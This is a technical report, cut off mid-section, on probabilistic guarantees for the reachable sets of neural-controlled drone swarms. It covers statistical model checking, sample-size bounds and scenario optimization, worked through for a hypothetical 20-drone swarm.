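# Statistical and conformal guarantees on the reachable sets of neural-controlled swarms

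## Reachable sets, learned swarm controllers and guarantees from sampled runs

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their flight without a pilot for each one. In many research swarms, a neural network controls every drone. Engineers train the network in simulation and copy it to each aircraft, and the copies react to one another in flight. The obvious hazard is collision. Crewed aircraft rely on pilots watching for traffic, collision-avoidance electronics and air traffic controllers, but small autonomous drones are too limited in size, weight and power to use these safeguards (*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, 2026). An operator therefore wants evidence before take-off that the controller keeps the drones apart.

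Reachability analysis is the branch of control theory that determines which states a system can reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance. The analyst then checks that none of those states is a collision. A computer can prove this for small systems. A swarm under neural control is usually too large for such a proof, so the analyst instead simulates many missions and derives a bound that holds with a stated probability. Three families of methods produce such bounds. Statistical model checking counts failures over simulated missions, scenario optimization fits a set around sampled trajectories, and conformal prediction resizes a predicted set until it covers enough of a fresh batch of runs.

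### The closed loop

*Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a control loop for quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. At each time step, a neural network receives a drone's position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation and rate of turn, and the relative positions and velocities of K neighbours. It outputs four motor thrusts. In large swarms, K is far smaller than the number of drones. The drones then move, and the next step starts from the new distances between them. Batra and colleagues trained the network on hundreds of millions of simulated steps, then flew it on teams of up to eight real quadrotors.

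A more recent system, *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has the same structure. Every drone runs a copy of one trained network on a very modest 168 MHz processor with 192 KB of memory. Each drone broadcasts its position and velocity by radio 50 times a second and feeds the data from its two closest neighbours into its network. The team flew six real drones and simulated 24.

In symbols, let xᵢ(k) be the state of drone i at step k, uᵢ(k) its command, dᵢ(k) the disturbance that acts on it (wind, for instance, or sensor noise) and π the neural network:

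uᵢ(k) = π( xᵢ(k), states of the neighbours of i at step k )

xᵢ(k+1) = f( xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k), dᵢ(k) )

Stacking the states of all the drones gives the joint state x(k), a vector of dimension n. The analysis has to use this joint state because the drones' equations are coupled and can't be solved separately. A gust that pushes one drone changes the input of its neighbours, whose evasive moves change the input of theirs, and after a second or two a drone on the far side of the swarm may be in a different place than it would have been without the gust. Nobody designs the collective motion directly. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, describe it as emergent, meaning that it results from interactions among the robots and with their surroundings. Flight tests of a single drone therefore reveal little about how the swarm will move.

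### Reachable sets and the limits of proof

The reachable set at time t is the set of all joint states the swarm can be in at that time. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write it in this form:

R(t) = { Φ(t; x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, d ∈ D }

Here X₀ is the set of allowed starting states, D is the set of allowed disturbances over time, and Φ is the map that takes a starting state and a disturbance to the state at time t. A reachable tube contains the states reachable at any time up to a horizon. Collision avoidance requires checking the whole tube, since a swarm can have a collision before it reaches a safe final state.

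Nobody can compute R(t) exactly for a realistic swarm. Formal tools compute a sound over-approximation, which is a set proven to contain all of R(t) for the given model. They start from a box of initial states, pass it through the network and the equations of motion, and bound the result from outside at each step. Any excess in one step's bound is carried into the next step's input.

The slack grows too large for several reasons. Verifying a piecewise-linear neural network exactly is NP-hard, so tools replace its nonlinear parts with looser linear bounds. Splitting the input box tightens those bounds, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that the slack grows with the time horizon and that the joint space of states and actions grows exponentially with the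 number of agents.

Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measured how computation time grows as cars are added to a platoon. Each car had three state variables, and the networks were small, with two hidden layers. Treating the platoon as one joint system took 4 seconds for one car, 563 seconds for three and 41,025 seconds, more than eleven hours, for five. Splitting the problem car by car took 21 seconds for five cars and gave the same bounds. The split worked because each car responds only to the one in front. In a swarm, a drone's neighbours change during the flight, so no such fixed chain exists.

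Proof tools have improved much since then. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) computed a sound reachable set for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state dimensions, in 0.2 seconds. Along the position axes, the set was on average only 1.37 times as wide as the region filled by 100,000 simulated samples, which took 2.2 seconds to generate. Dimension alone therefore no longer rules out a proof. But the calculation covered only two seconds of flight (100 steps of 0.02 seconds), and the coupling was a simple spring-like pull towards the centre of the swarm. Longer horizons remain the harder problem. For a single quadrotor under a neural controller, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the original horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. The median excludes cases in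 which the computed set became infinitely large, which happened in 42 percent of cases before the team subdivided the input.

A loose reachable set is correct but may be too large to prove safety. Suppose two drones fly 3 metres apart and the tool returns, for each, a box that extends 1.5 metres to either side. The boxes touch, so the analyst cannot rule out a crash even if none is possible. One such pair is enough to prevent a proof that the whole swarm is safe. Set-propagation methods also need an explicit model, which, according to *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026), may be unavailable or prohibitively complex for high-dimensional or black-box systems. A flight simulator with simulated radio delays and sensor faults is often a black box because it can be run but not written down as a usable formula.

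### A guarantee in two layers

Simulation does not overestimate the reachable set, because each run is exact for its own starting state and disturbances, provided the simulator is accurate. But a finite number of runs always leaves gaps in the set, so sampling alone cannot prove that a given region contains the whole set. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which the analyst checks a stated fraction of behaviours instead of all of them.

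The result has the same shape in all three families. Let R̂ be a set that the analyst has computed, and let V be its failure probability, the chance that a new mission leaves R̂. From N sampled missions the analyst derives a statement of this form:

Pᴺ( V > ε ) ≤ β

With confidence 1−β over the draw of the N missions, a new mission fails with probability at most ε. The same statement works without a set if "fails" means that two drones collide. Researchers call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.

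Dietrich and colleagues describe two layers of probability. The inner one, ε, concerns the next mission, whose starting positions and wind are random. The outer one, β, concerns the N sampled missions, which may by chance have been unusually calm, making the computed ε too low. If a thousand teams each drew their own N missions and reported a bound with β = 0.001, on average at most one team would report a false bound, and it could not tell this from its own data.

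Before any samples are drawn, the two probabilities can be added. The bound is false with probability at most β, and in that case one can assume that the next mission fails. Otherwise, the next mission fails with probability at most ε. The overall chance of failure is therefore at most ε + β. In practice, analysts make β tiny, since it enters the usual sample-size formulas only through a logarithm and lowering it requires far fewer extra missions than lowering ε. Dietrich and colleagues set β to one in a billion in their experiments.

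If R̂ contains no collision state, every mission that ends in a collision must have left R̂, so ε also bounds the probability of collision. Many missions that leave R̂ will do so harmlessly, by a few centimetres, and the bound does not distinguish them from crashes.

A second caution is that a set with high coverage can miss a large part of the states the swarm can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set contains a new sample with the prescribed probability but need not be close to the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. If one start in ten thousand sends the swarm 50 metres off course, a set with ε = 0.01 can leave out that excursion and still be valid.

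### What counts as one sample

The usual assumption is that the N missions are independent draws from one distribution, so the outcome of one carries no information about another. Conformal prediction often needs only the weaker condition that the data are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from one pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. For the two-layer guarantee, Dietrich and colleagues assume independence in all three methods they compare (conformal prediction, scenario optimization, and the holdout method, which tests a finished set on fresh missions).

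The states within one mission meet neither condition in general, because a drone's position at step 300 depends on its position at step 299 and the drones react to one another. The sampled unit here is therefore the mission, one complete run of the whole swarm. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) does the same for a single system, treating whole trajectories as independent and hence exchangeable. The choice of unit changes the measured success rate considerably. In simulated flights where the drones had to swap goals, Chiu and colleagues measured a success rate of 84 percent per drone and 48 percent per run, counting a run as successful only if every drone arrived without a collision.

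Real missions flown on the same afternoon may not be independent, because they share the same weather and ageing batteries. In simulation, the more common mistake is to retrain the network on its failures and then test it on the same missions. Those missions helped shape the controller, so they are no longer an independent sample for testing it.

A reachable set requires only the sets X₀ and D, without probabilities, but to sample runs the analyst must also decide how often each start and each disturbance occurs. Every ε is relative to that choice of distribution. Batra and colleagues, for example, placed their drones at random within 3 metres of the central axis of a simulated room, at heights between 0.25 and 2 metres. The same controller can have very different failure probabilities under different distributions. In the tests by Chiu and colleagues, the same network succeeded in 88 percent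 of whole runs when the drones flew straight across the room and in 48 percent when they swapped goals.

### The running example and the two open questions

The rest of the discussion uses one hypothetical swarm of 20 drones that share a single neural controller. Each drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, so the joint state has dimension n = 120. (Real quadrotor models also track orientation and rate of turn; the example leaves these to a low-level autopilot.) A mission lasts 60 seconds, simulated in 600 steps of 0.1 seconds. Two drones collide if they come within 0.5 metres of each other. With 190 pairs of drones, one mission involves 114,000 distance checks but counts as only one sample. Checking distances only at these steps is a modelling choice that can miss a grazing pass, since two drones approaching head-on at 2 metres per second each close 0.4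 metres between checks.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of sampled missions |
| n | dimension of the joint state, here 120 |
| ε | upper bound on the probability that a new mission fails |
| β | largest chance, over the draw of the N missions, that the bound ε is false |
| τ | total variation distance between the sampling distribution and the one met in use: the largest difference in probability that the two give to any one event |

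The usefulness of such a guarantee for this swarm depends on two questions, the first of which concerns very rare collisions. With ε = 0.01, an operator who flies 10,000 missions a year could see about a hundred failures and the bound would still hold. That may be tolerable if a failure means a drone drifting out of its corridor, but clearly not if it means a crash above a crowd, and the bound is the same in both cases. Marzari and colleagues list low-probability events over long horizons among the field's open challenges, for both proofs and sampling.

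The guarantee also depends on how accurate the simulator is. Proofs depend on a model too. Shen and Chou state that their planner's guarantees hold with respect to the learned dynamics. Sampling is harder in practice because realistic runs take a lot of time or computation. In a study of five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in a simplified simulator and 10 in a detailed one. The large N that makes ε small tends to come from the cruder model, and an analyst cannot learn τ from simulated missions alone, however many are run.

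## Statistical model checking: counting failures over simulated missions

Statistical model checking is the simplest of the three families because it records only whether each mission met a requirement, not where the swarm flew. The analyst states the requirement, simulates N missions, marks each one pass or fail, and calculates from the number of failures how high the failure probability could be. The exhaustive alternative, probabilistic model checking, explores every state of a model and runs out of memory on large ones. Sampling uses a constant amount of memory however many states the model has, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*.

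### Writing the requirement and scoring a mission

A program has to check the requirement, so it must be precise. Analysts usually write it in temporal logic, which adds words about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The main ones are "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "no drone descends until the landing pad is clear". For the running example, with pᵢ(k) as the position of drone i at step k, the requirement is:

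always, for k = 1 to 600: ‖pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k)‖ ≥ 0.5 m for every pair i ≠ j

Because of the 600-step limit, a finite simulation can show whether the swarm collides during a mission. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use a coin of unknown bias to illustrate the difficulty of having no such limit. If the coin has any chance of landing heads, it will eventually do so, but no finite run of tails can show that the chance is zero. Similarly, without a time limit or further assumptions, no amount of collision-free flight would show that the swarm never collides.

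For more complicated requirements, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) translates the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the facts that hold at each step. In one of the paper's pursuit games, an intruder has to breach a guarded area without a collision. The automaton tracks only whether the breach has happened and whether a collision has already ruled out success. A run passes if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Building the automaton can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but existing tools need only milliseconds for typical requirements.

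Before the first counted mission, the analyst fixes the network's weights, the sampling distribution and the number of missions, N. The simulator then calls the network as a black box at every step. Each mission is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability V, so bounding V from r failures in N trials is a standard statistical problem.

### Turning a count into a bound

Suppose that none of the N missions fails. If V were greater than ε, each mission would pass with probability less than 1−ε, and all N would pass with probability less than (1−ε)ᴺ. The analyst therefore picks N so that

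(1−ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1−ε) ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the result is 13.816 / 0.01005, which rounds up to 1,375 missions, or about 23 hours of simulated flight. Reducing β a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹, raises the number only to 2,062, but reducing ε tenfold, to 0.001, raises it to 13,809.

The formula does not depend on the number of drones or the size of the network. A swarm of 200 drones controlled by a network with a billion weights would need the same 1,375 missions, because each mission still yields a single pass or fail. Extra drones make each mission slower to simulate and usually make a collision somewhere in the swarm more likely, so a failure-free batch is harder to obtain.

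If some missions fail, the same argument uses the binomial distribution. The bound ε holds with confidence 1−β if a swarm with failure probability ε would produce r or fewer failures with probability at most β:

Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ ≤ β, summed over j = 0, …, r

Solving this for the smallest ε is called binomial tail inversion. The holdout method applies the same formula to a finished reachable set, counting a mission as a failure if it leaves the set. One failure in 1,375 missions raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent. To certify a 1 percent bound, an analyst needs 1,661 missions if the plan from the start is to tolerate one failure, and about 2,530 if it is to tolerate five.

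Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which an analyst can work out by hand:

V ≤ r/N + √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

Hoeffding's bound is valid, but it requires more missions than necessary when the swarm is safe. Its square-root margin is the same whether half the missions fail or none do, although counts vary much less when failures are rare. With no failures, certifying ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶ takes 69,078 missions, or 48 days of simulated flight, about fifty times as many as the exact calculation. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compared the two approaches for estimating a probability to within ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's bound required 18,445 runs, while the Clopper-Pearson interval, the two-sided form of the exact calculation, required at most 9,701. That maximum occurs when the true probability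 is one half, and the exact method needs fewer runs for rare events such as collisions. Budde and colleagues recommend against using Hoeffding's bound for probabilities.

The interval in most introductory textbooks can be far too narrow, because it approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve and estimates the spread from the data. When no mission fails, the estimated spread is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value V = 0 whether N is ten or ten million. Budde and colleagues tested this interval on a model in which a rare outcome dominates the average. With 500 runs, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value only about 39 percent of the time. Software often relies on such approximations. Budde and colleagues also surveyed tools and found that five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a method with a proven guarantee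 by default, compared with only two of the ten that choose the number of runs themselves.

### Testing one mission at a time

A fixed N wastes simulations on a plainly bad controller. Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the analyst check the evidence after every mission. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the swarm fails in 0.5 percent of missions (good) or in 1 percent (bad). Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by 0.995/0.99, and each failure halves them. The analyst accepts the swarm once the odds reach 1/β, a million to one, and rejects it once they fall to, say, one to a hundred.

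With no failures, acceptance takes 2,743 missions, twice as many as the fixed test. Each failure sets the count back by about 138 passes but does not end the test. The test takes roughly 75 missions on average to reject a controller that crashes in one mission out of ten. But if a swarm's true failure probability lies between 0.5 and 1 percent, a range known as the indifference region, the test has no guaranteed error rate for rejecting it and can run for a long time before stopping.

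The Bayesian variant starts from a prior, a probability distribution over V that describes what the analyst believes before the test, and updates it after each mission. If every value of V is equally plausible at the start, the probability that V exceeds ε after N passes and no failures is (1−ε)ᴺ⁺¹, so 1,374 missions suffice for the running example. This is almost the same number as the exact bound gives, but β has a different meaning. Here it is the probability that V exceeds ε given these data and this prior, while in the other methods it is the chance that the sampling procedure produces a false bound. A more confident prior can reduce the number of missions required without any new evidence. For example, a prior equivalent to 1,000 imaginary passes would reduce it to 374.

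*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) used a Bayesian test to check a limit on the probability that robots moving randomly on a grid collide within a set number of steps. At the same confidence, the Bayesian test needed fewer samples than Wald's test, and changing the prior had only a minor effect on the running time. Each robot's path is a separate random run in this model, and the logic compares several paths at once to detect a collision. This works for robots that move independently, but drones that react to one another must be simulated together, and a collision can then be detected from a single simulated mission.

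| Method | Missions needed if none fails (ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶) | What the analyst must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 69,078 | N |
| Binomial tail inversion | 1,375 | N |
| Wald's test, 0.5 against 1 percent | 2,743 | the two hypotheses and both error rates |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1,374 | the prior |

Binomial tail inversion is the natural default for certifying a finished swarm controller. It is exact, needs no prior, and makes the number of simulations easy to plan. Wald's test suits early development, when many controllers are bad enough to discard quickly.

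### Applications to swarms and neural policies

Researchers applied statistical model checking to drone swarms before neural controllers were common. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, studied small fixed-wing aircraft that search for a person in a disaster area by following hand-written rules modelled on the trails of army ants. They checked the property that at least one aircraft comes within range of the person within 30 minutes. Exhaustive checking worked for swarms of five to seven aircraft, but with eight or more the state space was too large, even for a computer with 196 GB of memory. Sampling, with 500 runs per estimate, worked for every size up to 20, and the results correlated strongly with those of an earlier, more detailed simulator.

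Gainer and colleagues reported an average interval of ±2 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give about ±7 points for 500 runs. They used the model checker PRISM, and Budde and colleagues list its default interval among those without a proven guarantee, so the ±2-point interval may be too narrow.

For this report, the study's larger weakness is that its model assumes the aircraft never collide, so no number of runs could reveal how often they do. In the earlier simulations, 195 of 7,500 aircraft (2.6 percent) collided over 500 missions. Since a collision involves at least two aircraft, this small rate per aircraft could mean collisions in as many as 97 missions, or nearly one in five.

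*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to neural policies. Its test case, Racetrack, is a car on a grid map that must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The task is modelled as a Markov decision process, which lists the available actions in each state and the probabilities of what follows. The network chooses the action, which leaves a purely random process to simulate. Because the problem is small, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues could also compute the best possible policy exhaustively and measure how far the network fell short of it, or check whether further training helped. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023), the main practical obstacle is that the technique requires a formal, executable model of the task. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues,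 2026) presents a newer tool that removes this obstacle by accepting any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning. The tool also selects the interval method automatically. A swarm simulator can therefore also remain a black box.

Adalat and colleagues certify several learning agents at once. They train the agents, freeze the joint strategy and run 1,000 new episodes for each of five training seeds. For each of eight games, they report the average 95 percent Hoeffding interval for one selected agent's objective. In a two-player pursuit game whose objective is to avoid all collisions, the estimated success rate was 100 percent and the interval ran from 95.7 to 100 percent. If all 1,000 episodes of a seed succeed, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data starts at 99.6 percent, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 4.3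 percent to about 0.4 percent. In a harvesting game with a required success rate of 80 percent, the estimate was 81.7 percent but the interval extended down to 77.4 percent, so the average interval doesn't show whether the requirement is met.

The same arithmetic can be used to certify a region of starting states. A safety certificate is a function that labels states from which a controller can keep a system safe. A neural network trained to approximate one will mislabel some states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a check that simulates runs from random states in the labelled region and applies the binomial formula to the number of unsafe runs. Their larger case study, a simulated racing car with seven state variables, used a million starting states, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

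If no run had failed, 2,292 starts would have been enough for those values. With a million starts, the formula tolerates about 9,400 failures if all the starts lie in the region, so the analyst does not have to shrink the region until every failure is gone. The certified region covered on average between 21 and 51 percent of the drivable states, depending on how the team trained the network. Each run lasted two seconds, so the guarantee does not cover later crashes. Adjusting the region's boundary after seeing the failures requires more than counting them, and Wang and colleagues use scenario optimization for that step.

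### What breaks the bound

All these formulas assume that the controller was fixed before the counted missions began and that the stopping rule did not depend on the results in ways the formula ignores. Engineers can easily violate either condition without noticing.

Suppose a team saves 100 versions of its network during training, flies them all on the same 1,375 missions and certifies one that never failed. If every version truly fails in slightly more than 1 percent of missions, each has up to a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes can approach one in 10,000. D'Argenio and colleagues describe the standard remedy for multiple comparisons, dividing β among the candidates. With 100 versions, this raises the requirement to 1,833 missions. Alternatively, the team can select a version on one batch of missions and certify it on 1,375 fresh ones.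 Adalat and colleagues did this, choosing the learner and agent from one set of episodes and reporting results from an independent set. If the missions were also used as training data, β can't simply be divided among the candidates, because training searches through a practically unlimited number of networks.

Stopping when the count looks good has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst plans 1,375 missions, sees one failure, and continues to 1,661 because one failure is acceptable there. Each calculation is correct for a plan made in advance, but the combined procedure has two chances to pass a bad swarm. If the true failure probability is exactly 1 percent, the chance of a false certificate rises from 1 to about 1.8 in a million. With β this small, a few extra checks add little risk. The risk is greater at ordinary confidence levels and with constant checking. Kueffner and colleagues show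 that, for common types of interval, an analyst who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to reach a point where the interval excludes the true value, and can stop there. They found that most published work in their branch of statistical model checking reuses its full error allowance at every check, which invalidates the correctness proofs.

If the checks are planned, the analyst can allot half of β to the first check, a quarter to the next, and so on, so that the total never exceeds β. For the running example, this raises the first target from 1,375 to 1,444 failure-free missions. Confidence sequences are more efficient. These are intervals built to be correct at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the analyst may stop at any time. In tests on Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities, the tool by Kueffner and colleagues needed on average a fiftieth as many samples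 as the previous best approach. The tool was estimating the highest probability of reaching a goal under any choice of actions, so the saving does not carry over directly to counting whole missions under one fixed controller.

Retraining after certification creates a new controller with its own failure probability, even if the change was meant to fix a single known collision. The new network may avoid that collision but behave differently elsewhere, and the old missions don't test it because the old network flew them. Changing the number of drones, the autopilot or the collision distance also requires a new test. At ε = 0.01, the test takes 23 hours of simulated flight, which parallel computers can finish much faster, so repeating it after every update is usually practical. A far smaller acceptable failure probability requires much more simulation.

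### One number for one property

A successful test of the running example shows, with the stated confidence, that the chance of a collision in a new mission is at most 1 percent under the chosen distribution. The test counts only collisions, so a mission in which two drones pass 0.51 metres apart counts the same as one in which they never come within 5 metres of each other.

Some of the lost detail is easy to recover. The analyst can score saved missions against further requirements, such as staying inside a corridor or landing on time, and divide β among these. Adalat and colleagues do this for the objectives of several agents and note that the same runs can be used for all of them. The analyst can also record the smallest separation in each mission and apply the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for bounded quantities other than probabilities. It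 bounds the whole distribution at once, so the analyst can read off the probability of coming within 0.5 metres, 1 metre or any other distance without a further correction. But the band is as wide as Hoeffding's. At β = 10⁻⁶, it is about ±7 percentage points for 1,375 missions, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes 72,544 missions.

Even a complete curve of separations does not show where the drones are. An air traffic controller deciding which airspace to keep clear, or a planner routing a second swarm past the first, needs a region that the drones will stay inside. Counting can test a proposed region but cannot construct one.

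## Scenario optimization: fitting a set around sampled trajectories

Scenario optimization constructs such a region from simulated missions, called scenarios. The analyst chooses a family of sets, such as boxes or ellipsoids, simulates N missions, and finds the smallest member of the family that contains every sampled end state. A theorem then bounds the probability that a new mission ends outside that set.

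The method also works for a single number. Suppose the analyst records the closest approach between any two drones in each of 1,375 missions, and the smallest is 0.8 metres. Then, with confidence 1−10⁻⁶, at most 1 percent of new missions will bring two drones closer than that. The analyst gets this distance from the data, but would have to fix it in advance for a pass-or-fail test with the same number of missions.

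### Finding the smallest set

Let zᵢ be the end state of mission i, and let θ be the list of parameters that determine the set's size, position and shape. The function g(z, θ) is zero or negative when z lies inside the set. The analyst solves

minimize Vol(θ) subject to g(zᵢ, θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

where Vol measures the size of the set. Devonport and Arcak, in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, did this for ellipsoids and boxes. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n(n+1)/2 parameters for its shape and n for its position, and a standard solver can find the smallest one. A box has 2n parameters and needs no solver, because its faces lie at the smallest and largest sampled value of each coordinate.

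Their test case was a powered leg brace that helps a person stand up, with six state variables and an uncertain body weight. They simulated 1,510 runs to obtain ellipsoids with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. In 46,052 further test runs, the ellipsoids for three points in time contained between 99.3 and 99.7 percent of the states, above the guaranteed 95 percent. The simulations took 76 minutes and the optimization 24 seconds.

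*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) adds zonotopes to these families. A zonotope is a box-like shape whose edges can point in directions other than the coordinate axes. If the analyst fixes m edge directions beforehand, the zonotope has n + m free parameters, far fewer than an ellipsoid unless m is very large.

### Why a few missions determine the answer

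Most of the sampled missions have no effect on the fitted set. For example, deleting a mission that ended in the middle of the box leaves the box unchanged. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) defines a support scenario as one whose removal changes the solution. For a box, these are the missions that touch a face. The box in the running example has 120 dimensions and therefore 240 faces, so there can be at most 240 support scenarios.

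The same limit holds for any convex problem, meaning one in which any blend of two acceptable parameter settings is also acceptable and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores. *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) explains that a convex problem with d parameters never has more than d support scenarios.

This limit bounds the chance that a new mission falls outside the box. Suppose there are N+1 missions and the box is fitted to the first N. The last mission falls outside it only if that mission is a support scenario for the full set of N+1. At most d of the N+1 missions are support scenarios, and because the missions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be one. The chance that the last mission falls outside is therefore at most d/(N+1). For a box fitted to 50,764 missions, that is 240/50,765, or just under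 half a percent.

That figure is an average over all the batches the analyst might have drawn. To get a bound with a stated confidence, the analyst can pick any d of the N missions and fit a box to them alone. The other N−d missions are fresh tests of that box. If the box is bad, meaning it misses more than a fraction ε of new missions, the others all land inside it with probability less than (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d missions, so the probability that at least one choice gives a bad box containing all the others is at most C(N, d)(1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. The box fitted to all N missions is one of these candidates, so the probability that it is bad has the same bound.

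A sharper argument for convex problems leads to the condition

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, d−1

This is the binomial formula from statistical model checking with r = d−1, so fitting d parameters requires as many missions as a test planned to tolerate d−1 failures. With one parameter, the condition reduces to (1−ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which gives the 1,375 missions in the closest-approach example.

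### How the number of missions grows with the swarm

A simpler condition, slightly stricter than necessary, shows the growth directly:

N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + d )

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Devonport and Arcak replace the 2 with e/(e−1), about 1.58, which reduces the number of missions by a fifth. The table shows the simple and binomial conditions applied to the swarm of 20 drones, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

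| Set for the joint state | Free parameters d | Missions, simple formula | Missions, binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, one free size | 1 | 2,964 | 1,375 |
| Box | 240 | 50,764 | about 32,000 |
| Separate ellipsoid for each drone | 540 | 110,764 | about 66,000 |
| One ellipsoid for the whole swarm | 7,380 | 1,478,764 | about 780,000 |
| Separate box at each of 600 time steps | 144,000 | 28.8 million | about 14.6 million |

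By the simple formula, the joint ellipsoid needs 1.48 million missions, or 2.8 years of simulated flight. Its parameter count grows with the square of the swarm's size, so 40 drones would need 5.8 million missions. The box's parameter count grows only linearly, so it would need about 99,000 missions for 40 drones.

The ellipsoid's extra parameters let it capture correlations between drones. If a gust pushes two neighbouring drones the same way, their positions vary together, and a tilted ellipsoid can exclude the states in which one moves towards the other. A box allows each drone to be anywhere in its own range regardless of where the others are, so it may include collisions that never occur in any simulation.

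Every row of the table except the last concerns the state at one moment, but collision avoidance requires the whole tube. Under the simple formula, fitting a separate box at every step would take 55 years of simulated flight. Much less simulation is needed if the shape of the tube is fixed beforehand, for example from an earlier batch of missions, and only a scale factor for the whole tube is fitted. The guarantee then requires 1,375 missions, however many drones and time steps there are. But a badly chosen shape must be enlarged a lot to contain every sampled mission, and the resulting tube may be too large to be useful.

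### Discarding outliers

One freak mission can stretch the whole set, because the set must contain every sample. Sampling and discarding lets the analyst remove k missions and refit. The condition, which Dietrich and colleagues use in their 2026 comparison, becomes

C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k+d−1

The discarded missions count as k additional failures, and the factor in front compensates for the freedom to choose which ones to discard.

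That factor equals 1 when there is only one parameter, so an analyst who scales a fixed tube and discards the worst k missions needs as many missions as a pass-or-fail test designed to tolerate k failures. The factor is large for a box with 240 parameters, where discarding ten missions raises the binomial requirement from about 32,000 missions to about 44,000.

Discarding samples shrinks the set more when the sample is large. Dietrich and colleagues scaled a fixed ellipse at ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. With 1,047 samples they could discard 6, or 0.6 percent, which reduced the ellipse's area, about 19.5, by only 0.2. With 72,347 samples they could discard 3,231, or 4.5 percent, and the area fell by 2.6. They also show that when the scale is the only parameter, as it is here, the method can yield the same set as conformal prediction.

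*On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2023) points out that the standard discarding bound is not tight. It analyses a procedure that solves a series of problems and at each step removes all the missions that hold the current set in place, and possibly others.

### Non-convex sets and "wait-and-judge"

Suppose a swarm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Its reachable set then has two separate parts, and any single box or ellipsoid that contains both also contains the obstacle. Excluding the obstacle requires a more flexible family of sets, but the number of parameters in such a family may bound the number of support scenarios only loosely, or not at all.

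The wait-and-judge approach counts the support scenarios after solving the problem and computes ε from that count. Campi and Garatti, in *Wait and judge*, showed that an analyst who has d parameters but observes only k support constraints can draw conclusions close to those for a problem with k parameters from the outset. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) developed a version for non-convex problems. With s support scenarios, the bound that Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak take from it is the ε that solves

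N · C(N, s) · (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ˢ = β

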